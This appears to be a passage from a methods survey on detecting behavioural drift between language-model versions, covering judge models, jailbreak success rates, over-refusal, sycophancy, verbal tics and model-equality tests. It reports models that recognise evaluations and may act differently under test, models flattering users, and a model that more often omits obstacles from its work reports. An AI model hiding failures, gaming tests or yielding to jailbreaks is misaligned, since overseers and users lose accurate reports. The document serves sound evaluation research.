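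Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine tests. Pooling all the flips works best when damage is widespread, and using the largest standardized drop works best when damage is confined to one task. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, falls in between. For one compressed version of Llama, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.014. The lower value could reflect a real loss on one task, or it could be luck, since the team tried more than a dozen altered models. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, clustering and corrections for multiple tests. Tests that run every day need methods designed for continuous checking.

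### When the judge changes

Many of these scores come from a judge model, which is often a hosted model that its provider can update too. If the judge changes, a monitor may report drift in a model that hasn't changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, 59 percent of the top-rated group changed, and the new judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. A newer judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain from one release of the MiniMax models to the next.

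*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a set of anchors, which are old answers with fixed human labels, and having the judge score them regularly. The anchors never change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Observers who have stored every reply can also have the new judge rescore the old version's replies, so that the same judge scores both versions.

The same judge applied to both versions doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is $r$, the judge reports $sr + f(1-r)$, and the reported change between two versions is

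$$(s-f)(r_2-r_1)$$

The false flags mostly cancel out, though they shrink the measured change somewhat. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice caught 77 percent of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged no correct ones, so a true rise of 10 points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points.

This works only if $s$ and $f$ stay the same, and an update can change them even if the judge stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that even stronger judges had a bias related to answer length. If a new version writes longer answers, such a judge may score it differently for that reason alone. A null test won't expose the problem. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that two samples from the same model should get equal average scores from any judge, however biased. Checking some of both versions' answers by hand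 is a better safeguard.

Kaplan found that the classifier adds little noise, but that finding covers only how often one judge disagrees with itself. Messing measured how much different judges disagree with each other. On 141 items from a safety test, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Together the results are a good argument for choosing a judge carefully and keeping it throughout a study.

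### What if the model recognizes the test?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it behaves with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it realizes that a simulated action has no consequences. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and another in which awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

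If both versions recognize the test equally often and react in the same way, a comparison can still detect a change in how they behave under test, but it may be weak evidence of how they treat users. An update that makes the model better at spotting tests is worse, because the model could then look safer without treating users any differently. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss this awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about evaluations that a model picks up in training may make it act more safely even when it never mentions a test.

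Kaplan's questions were easy to recognize as tests; two judge models rated their resemblance to a test 6 out of 7 on average. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not drift any less than answers to the others. That is mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but it doesn't show whether a model would hide a change on purpose. Prompts drawn unpredictably from real use would be harder to recognize as tests. A business that runs its own chatbot has plenty of those, but most outsiders have none.

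## How are refusals and jailbreak resistance tracked across versions?

A rise in refusals can mean that a model has become safer or merely less helpful. To tell which, an observer needs to measure both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that produce an answer judged harmful by a person or an automated grader.

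The numbers in this table are invented:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| New, more cautious about everything | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| New, better at telling requests apart | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

A test that used only harmful requests could not distinguish the two new versions. Youden's J, in the last column, differs between them, but it gives equal weight to the rates of answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, switching from the old version to the more cautious new one would stop 15 more harmful requests and block 2,475 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the 15 are, so it is better to report both rates than J alone.

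A yes-or-no count of refusals doesn't fully capture attack success, because a model can agree to a harmful request and then write something useless, or decline it and then supply the content anyway. The count also misses partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to biology questions on a five-step scale and found that half of 18 leading models often gave partial help with caveats on the riskiest questions.

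### Ten GPT snapshots

The 2023 comparison of GPT-4's March and June versions found fewer answers to sensitive questions and a less effective jailbreak. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, began a longer series the same year and later extended it to ten OpenAI snapshots, the last from November 2024. They took questions from a collection of forbidden requests and put them to each snapshot plainly, then with three automated attack methods called GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the average share of requests rejected over three runs, so higher is safer:

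| Snapshot | No attack | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
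| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

Jailbreak resistance rose and then fell across versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It rose steadily across versions of GPT-4o, but from a low start. Moving from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 to the first GPT-4o would have cut the rejection rate for TAP attacks from 72 to 21 percent. Repeated runs usually differed by less than 3 percentage points, so random variation between answers does not explain the larger swings.

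All ten were announced snapshots, but customers who used the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` moved from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on February 16, 2024, without changing anything themselves. As the table shows, the newer version rejected far more of the plain questions (97.5 percent, up from 71.3) but was no better at resisting PAIR or TAP. A test with only plain questions would have overstated the improvement.

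Another problem is that many of the plain questions are not harmful. They come from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues assembled from providers' usage policies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten questions about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. GPT-4's rejections of plain questions jumped from 54 to 91 percent in November 2023, and some of that increase may have been wrongful refusals. It's hard to say how much, since the study had no separate set of harmless questions.

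Some evidence suggests that safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best but did worst at simple classification, often because it ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's new safety systems were responsible, but could not check. Instead, they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2 7B, on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then rejected 81 percent of plain forbidden questions, up from 31 percent, but its accuracy at labeling the sentiment of film reviews fell from 84 to 52 percent. Accuracy fell on three of five classification tasks and rose on the other two, where it had been close to zero. The experiment shows that one kind of safety training can reduce accuracy on some tasks, but it does not establish that OpenAI's safety systems caused GPT-3.5's poor classification results.

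### Releases from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons also cover announced releases, and resistance still doesn't improve consistently. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. It applied two attack families, TAP and PAP, to each request, for 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

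| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest of the three models was the easiest to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding three times as often as against its predecessor. With so many attempts, sampling noise cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because Fable 5 returned an empty response to almost half the attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among answered attempts, the difference shrinks to about 2 points under TAP but remains large under PAP.

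The answered-only rates need some caution because each model answered a different set of requests. Giving no answer also protects against misuse, but the test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would also leave legitimate requests unanswered.

A bigger problem is that the attacker changed too. An older Qwen model wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one wrote those on Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally in both families, but the PAP rate rose far more. That argument is weak, since a better writer may matter most where the attack gets a single try. Franco's stronger argument is that TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent, and a better attacker should not make a model look safer. Fable 5.1 probably did become easier to persuade, but the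 size of the change can't be known until someone runs the newer attacker on Fable 5.

People rather than models judged the answers in a comparison by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of four model families:

| Models compared | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
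|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which could partly explain why their attack success rates rose. GPT's average rose because attacks with images succeeded 27 percent of the time, up from 9, even though the rate for text-only attacks fell from 30 percent to 26. The group of raters shrank from 17 people to 12 between the two rounds, but a stricter second group should have made all four families look worse, so the raters alone don't explain the pattern. The sizes of the changes are less certain because the paper's text gives lower first-round rates for GPT and Claude than its table does.

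*JailMeter* (2026) reports more encouraging results from rerunning 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within a single family. Small models sometimes scored well only because they could not follow the attack's complicated instructions and produced irrelevant text.

Wrongful refusals have also risen in some model families and fallen in others. Researchers measure them with sets of harmless prompts, such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless tasks, such as judging whether a text is polite, when a prompt assigned them a demographic persona. Llama's wrongful refusals fell to almost zero by the Llama 3 series. Qwen's also fell, from as much as 17 percent in one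 early model to about 2 percent at most in the next generation. Early versions of Google's Gemma rarely refused, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 7.7 percent of the politeness tasks and 13.2 percent of those about offensiveness.

Weidener and colleagues tracked refusals of both dangerous and benign requests in biology. They wrote 141 prompts in groups of three. Each group asked for the same protein-design task with a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" target (one linked to dangerous organisms or toxins). Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times. Youden's J, calculated here from the dual-use and benign refusal rates, was 65 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at catching dual-use requests. This suggests that it refused more benign research requests.

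J needs careful interpretation here, though, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing one isn't clearly correct. On 15 separate prompts that any model should refuse, all four Anthropic models refused every time, so this small set could not show any difference between them.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The same model can have different attack success rates because studies use different denominators. Franco divides by attempts, and Fable 5.1 had 1,282 confirmed successes in 15,652 attempts, or 8.2 percent. But each request was tried twice, once per attack family. Many other studies would report the share of requests that succeeded at least once, which would be 16.4 percent if no request had succeeded in both families.

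Counting by request also makes the result depend on how many tries each request gets. If every try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for five attempts and 18 percent for ten. A monitor that went from five attempts to ten between spring and autumn would report a serious decline in safety even if the model had not changed.

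Asking a model the same harmful question repeatedly can get a harmful answer without any jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2. When the model answered each request once, a judge model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing found no successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's errors, since one wrongly flagged answer is enough to count as a success. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless answers would flag at least one answer in a set of 100 harmless ones about 39 percent of the time.

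A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the model. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack family on three open models in three ways. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0 percent, a trained classifier gave 62.7 percent, and the judge model from the repeated-tries test gave 2.7 percent. Many of the answers contained neither a refusal nor any help. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for scoring just repeated the request. A phrase search can also miss real jailbreaks. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks, and about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning before giving the harmful content.

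Even with a panel of judges, researchers must choose how many votes count as a success. If one vote out of five had been enough, the success rates would have been 10.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 9.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which reverses their order. With a unanimous vote, the rates would have been 1.4 and 4.1 percent. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, so the comparison between the two Fable models is more robust than the one between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8.

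Even a fixed judge can make different mistakes on different versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both truly produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but it tends to miss harmful answers from one and flag harmless answers from the other, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. They also cite a real case, a study in which both judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made that error with other models.

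Jailbreak resistance can also change when the model itself does not. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the weights and attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality instructions unrelated to safety. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 2 to 58 percent, and another's against Llama 3.1 fell from 54 to 2 percent. Without an attack, every model refused every harmful request under all the system prompts, so a simple refusal test would have missed these shifts. The models were small and open, and it is unknown whether the largest hosted models are as sensitive to the system prompt.

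Filters can have a similar effect. In the biology study, 99.8 percent of the Anthropic models' refusals carried the same reason code, and their refusals of the 15 clearly harmful prompts all came back as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals more to how they accessed the models than to the weights. If a provider changed such a filter, users would see a real change in behavior, but that change would not show that the provider had retrained the model.

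### Frozen and adaptive attack sets

A frozen attack set is a list of prompts that an observer sends unchanged to every version. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes new prompts for each version and revises them based on the model's responses. A frozen set is better for detecting change because both versions get identical inputs. The observer can therefore use the paired tests described earlier, and if the success rate changes, the prompts cannot be the cause.

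But a fixed set of prompts becomes less reliable over time. Once the prompts are public, a provider can train against them, and their success rate will then fall even if the model is no harder to break with new ones. This could explain part of the decline that *JailMeter* found. A fixed set can also become less effective without such training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways, so a redesigned model may resist old prompts simply because it represents text differently.

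The fixed-template attacks in Franco's study had almost stopped working. In nearly 47,000 attempts per model, they succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. TAP, an adaptive attack, succeeded 8.5 and 5.0 percent of the time on the same requests. An observer with only the fixed templates would have concluded that both models were practically unbreakable, and could not have detected further improvement. Old prompts are still worth running, because a rise from such a low rate would mean that an old defense had stopped working.

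An adaptive attack shows more realistically what a determined person could get out of the current version, but its result depends on the attacker as well as the model. To compare versions, an observer has to use the same attacker model, the same number of tries and the same scoring model, if one guides the search. Franco's attacker and scoring model for TAP both changed between versions. The judges confirmed 94 percent of the successes the new scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60 percent of those the old one flagged on Fable 5, so the new scorer was probably more selective and may have missed more real successes.

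An attacker that is never updated becomes weaker relative to what real attackers use, which is why Franco replaced the first one. It is better to run both the old and new attackers on the same model version before retiring the old one, to show how much of any rise is due to the attacker. This works only while the provider still offers that version.

Cost and time also limit how often anyone can run adaptive tests. Franco abandoned a third attack family against Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024, but only on classification, because they didn't have time to repeat all their attacks. None of these studies tracked jailbreak resistance from week to week. If a provider had quietly changed a filter or a system prompt between two rounds of testing, the researchers would have attributed the effect to the new release.

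## How are sycophancy, answer length and verbal habits tracked?

A single answer is usually enough to recognize a refusal, but not to show that a model tends to flatter users, pad its answers or overuse certain words. An observer has to compare many answers, either with what the same model writes under slightly different conditions or with what an earlier version wrote.

### Turning sycophancy into a number

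Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy or the users' interests. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

One way to measure sycophancy is to ask a question with a known answer, object to a correct reply without giving a good reason, and see whether the model changes its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" reversed 46 percent of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those reversals may have corrected mistakes. To separate the two cases, the SycEval benchmark labels changes from right to wrong "regressive" and changes from wrong to right "progressive". According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found sycophancy of either kind in about 58 percent of cases, and most of the changes were progressive.

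The most useful number for tracking drift is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects. A version that never changed its answers would score zero, so the share of wrong answers it corrects should be reported too. Both versions should answer the same questions, ideally ones that both got right at first. Otherwise a better model can look more sycophantic because it now gets some hard questions right, but with less confidence, and changes those answers more easily. A neutral request to answer again shows how many answers would have changed without an objection. The wording of the objection must also stay fixed, because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate.

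Many questions have no right answer, so researchers test for sycophancy on them with pairs of prompts that differ only in the view the user states. A model that agrees with a user who likes a plan may have agreed anyway, but if it also agrees with a user who dislikes the same plan, it is following the user. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the ELEPHANT benchmark applies this idea to disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It counts a model as sycophantic if the model tells both sides of the same dispute that they did nothing wrong.

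Simpler tests state one opinion per question, offer two answers and count how often the model picks the user's. If the stated opinions are evenly split, a model with firm views of its own will match them half the time, so the neutral score is 50 percent, not zero. The order of the answers can also swamp the result. The open model Gemma 2 27B had a 93 percent bias toward option A in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which therefore showed each of its 300 questions in both orders and compared logprobs:

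$$s = \log p(\text{answer that matches the user}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

If being listed first adds a fixed amount $b$ to an answer's advantage, the two orders give $s+b$ and $s-b$, and averaging them cancels $b$. Counting how often the model picks the user's answer is much less sensitive. A model that always picked option A would match the user in exactly half of the prompts, even if its pull toward the user's view had doubled since the last version. The averaged measure needs logprobs, which many endpoints do not return.

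Neither method detects lavish praise for a mediocre poem. A judge model can score praise, but someone still has to decide how much is too much. ELEPHANT uses the same judge to score both model replies and replies written by people, which gives a human baseline.

Sycophancy measures are not interchangeable. The four tests in the Syco-bench benchmark cover habits such as picking sides and accepting delusions, and *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between them. An update could easily raise one kind of sycophancy without changing the others, so a monitor that tracks only one score may miss the change.

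### Has sycophancy risen or fallen between versions?

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared three generations of Google's Gemini models, all announced releases. Eight models answered 350 prompts designed to invite agreement or praise, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise). The first three rows below cover only prompts that demanded praise for the user's intellect or abilities, which drew the most sycophancy. All the figures come from runs without an added instruction against sycophancy.

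| Models | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, demands for praise | 2.41 | 3.88 | not tested |
| Flash, demands for praise | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |
| Pro, demands for praise | not tested | 4.15 | 3.19 and 3.29 (two variants) |
| All models, all prompts | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |

Sycophancy rose sharply in Gemini 2.5 and then fell back to about its earlier level. The 2.0 group had no Pro model, which slightly skews the comparison of overall averages but does not explain the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.86 over all prompts, so the two smaller 2.5 models must have averaged about 2.5, still well above their predecessors.

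The judge is a bigger worry because it was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models under test, and Keough kept no record of whether a backup judge had scored some of the replies. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average, so the Gemini judge was at least not lenient overall. The human check adds little because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other acquaintance. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is the safer finding because the main judge belonged to neither generation.

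A pass-or-fail test of whether the model had carried out the request counted 94 percent of the 1,760 replies with moderate sycophancy scores as refusals, so it would have missed most of this behavior. In another case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary, and the reply passed despite receiving the maximum sycophancy score. Moderate cases are also the hardest to score consistently. When four judges rated the same replies, their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 1.66 points in the moderate range, compared with 0.14 for replies with little or no sycophancy.

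Keough's instructions to the models affected sycophancy more than the model generation did. A short system prompt that put truth above agreement cut the average score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A provider that quietly added or removed such a prompt could therefore change sycophancy more than any of these releases did. Averaging runs with and without such instructions also hides drift. In Keough's data, it shrank the rise from version 2.0 to version 2.5 from 0.74 points to 0.40.

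Other families moved in different directions. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 69.5 percent for GPT-4o to 36 percent for the much later GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, but rose from 63 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 84.5 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. As with jailbreaks, extra tries raise the rate. With three tries per prompt, GPT-5.2 failed at least once on 59 percent of prompts. Independent tries would have given 74 percent, so the failures must cluster on certain prompts. Grok 4 failed 99 percent of the time on the first try, so this test could show almost no worsening in a later Grok.

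*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend toward more sycophancy across the industry when it compared models by release date. It gave 102 models from 17 companies the same 30 tasks, each with two opposite user leanings, and had one fixed judge count the considerations for and against the user's leaning. Separate scores for flattery and agreement showed no upward trend either. This is compatible with Keough's result, because one model family can get worse for a generation and then recover without creating an industry-wide trend. The industry average would therefore not reassure people who use only that family.

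### Longer answers and padded answers

Testers can track answer length by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the lengths of the replies. Two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so it is safer to count words or to run both sets of answers through one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A few very long replies can also dominate an average. The median of the new-to-old length ratios, calculated for each prompt, is less easily distorted.

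Observers should count hidden reasoning tokens separately from those in the visible answer. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of its November 2026 models, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". The saving could come from shorter reasoning, shorter answers or both, but a reader would directly notice only the shorter answers.

A longer answer may be padded, or it may contain more information. To tell which, a tester can list in advance the points that a good answer to each prompt should cover. Suppose the old version covers 8 of 10 points in 200 words. If the new one covers the same 8 in 300 words, the extra 100 are probably padding. If it covers all 10 in 300 words, the answer has improved, even though the number of points per 100 words has dropped from 4 to 3.3. Scoring by points per 100 words alone would penalize the better answer,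 so it makes sense to report both coverage and length. Judge models can check coverage, but they need a fixed list of points, because a judge biased toward long answers may otherwise score padded ones higher.

### Counting words

Testers can track a verbal habit by giving each version the same prompts and counting the answers that contain a particular word. Suppose "goblin" appears in 20 of the old version's answers and 55 of the new version's, out of the same total, a rise of 175 percent. If nothing had changed, each of those 75 answers would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 15,000 tries.

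That is convincing if the observer chose the word beforehand. It is much less convincing if a program checked 10,000 equally common words and reported the most lopsided, because at least one of them would look this extreme by chance about half the time. If the same proportions held in a sample twice as large, the split would be 40 to 110, which would almost never arise by chance, even among 10,000 words. It also helps to count the answers that contain the word rather than every mention, because a single fairy tale could mention goblins thirty times.

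### The goblins

This example is based on a real case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not find this especially alarming.

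The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained online that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". A second investigation split the traffic by the personality users had selected in ChatGPT's settings. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

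Those two figures imply that goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the other responses mentioned a goblin, and Nerdy responses originally had the same rate. When the Nerdy rate rose to 78 in 10,000, the rate over all traffic would have reached only about 3 in 10,000. The word would still have been too rare to affect any general measure of accuracy or user satisfaction. To detect the rise reliably, an outsider would have needed roughly 80,000 answers per version drawn from all traffic, but only about 1,000 per version with the Nerdy setting on.

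The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a form of training that gives a model's answers scores, called rewards, and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

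OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and later training used some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

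OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Anyone tracking only that setting would have thought the problem ended in March. OpenAI employees noticed the words as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress them.

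Nobody had a goblin metric beforehand because designers test for properties they already care about, and each mention of a goblin, taken alone, was harmless or even charming. The users who first complained described a tone rather than a specific word. The one automatic score that did respond to goblins was higher for responses that contained them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor

Providers compare versions on traits they have listed. For example, in its system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the release), OpenAI describes the model as more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In November 2026, the company compared GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles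 that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

This difference was visible because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a separate test for it, called "Blocker Deception". *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats a headline that Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, but a doubling from 1 to 2 percent would matter much less to users than one from 30 to 60 percent. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so customers who use the model elsewhere may see more of them.

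Scores that stay level are also weaker evidence than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that such scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The system card's summary gives this some support, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor. Comparing figures from different system cards is also risky. OpenAI's change log records updates to some alignment evaluations after publication, so two cards may use the same name for slightly different tests.

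### Looking for differences nobody listed

A program can also compare two versions without a list of traits. The simplest method is to run the word count described above over the whole vocabulary, with a correction for the number of words. Another is to train a classifier to predict which version wrote an answer. If it does no better than chance on answers left out of its training, any difference is too subtle for that classifier. If it does better, the features it relies on may be worth examining.

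Language models can help find differences that are harder to count, such as a more familiar tone. An observer gives a model pairs of answers to the same prompts, with the versions labeled only A and B, and asks what distinguishes them. The model's suggestions are only hypotheses. To test one, the observer turns it into a scoring question and has a judge apply it to answers from new prompts, without telling the judge which version wrote each answer. A model asked for differences will usually list some, so the whole procedure needs a null test to show how many are false.

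OpenAI used Codex for a narrower comparison, to find the cause of the goblin mentions that people had already noticed. The same kind of comparison between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor, run separately for each personality, might well have turned up the word without anyone having to complain.

Such a search ranks differences by how easy they are to detect, which has little to do with how much they matter. Any two versions will differ in hundreds of harmless ways, and someone has to read through the list. The search is also poor at finding what an answer leaves out. A report that omits a missing file can look normal beside one written after the work went smoothly. Catching the omission requires a record of what the model did as well as what it wrote.

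Realistic tasks with full records help with this. For its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model with an earlier one in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and the newer model received about half as many of the more serious flags. But a monitor could flag only the kinds of behavior it had been set up to recognize.

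## How can outsiders test whether two endpoints serve the same model?

An outsider can collect answers from two endpoints and use a two-sample test to assess whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. This doesn't require guessing which trait an update might have changed, but it only checks whether the served system has changed at all.

Suppose a tester draws prompts $x$ from a fixed set. One endpoint returns the answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$ and the other with probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The null hypothesis is

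$$H_0:\quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the set and every answer } y$$

The samples from $P$ can come from open weights that the tester runs, from the developer's official endpoint, or from the same endpoint a month earlier. Earlier samples are usually the only option for catching a silent update to a closed model, so someone has to have saved them.

Whole answers are hard to compare because so many are possible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than $10^{255}$ different 50-token answers. In a few hundred samples, the same long answer may never appear twice, even if nothing has changed. A practical test therefore has to compare something simpler.

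### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that scores how alike two answers are. If two endpoints serve the same model, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers as much, on average, as it resembles other answers from its own endpoint. The MMD measures how far this fails:

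$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each endpoint, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. Let $\phi(y)$ be a list of numbers that describes an answer $y$, chosen so that $k(y,y')$ is the dot product $\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')$, and let $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ be the average lists for the two endpoints. The formula is then the squared distance $\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$, which expands into the three terms above.

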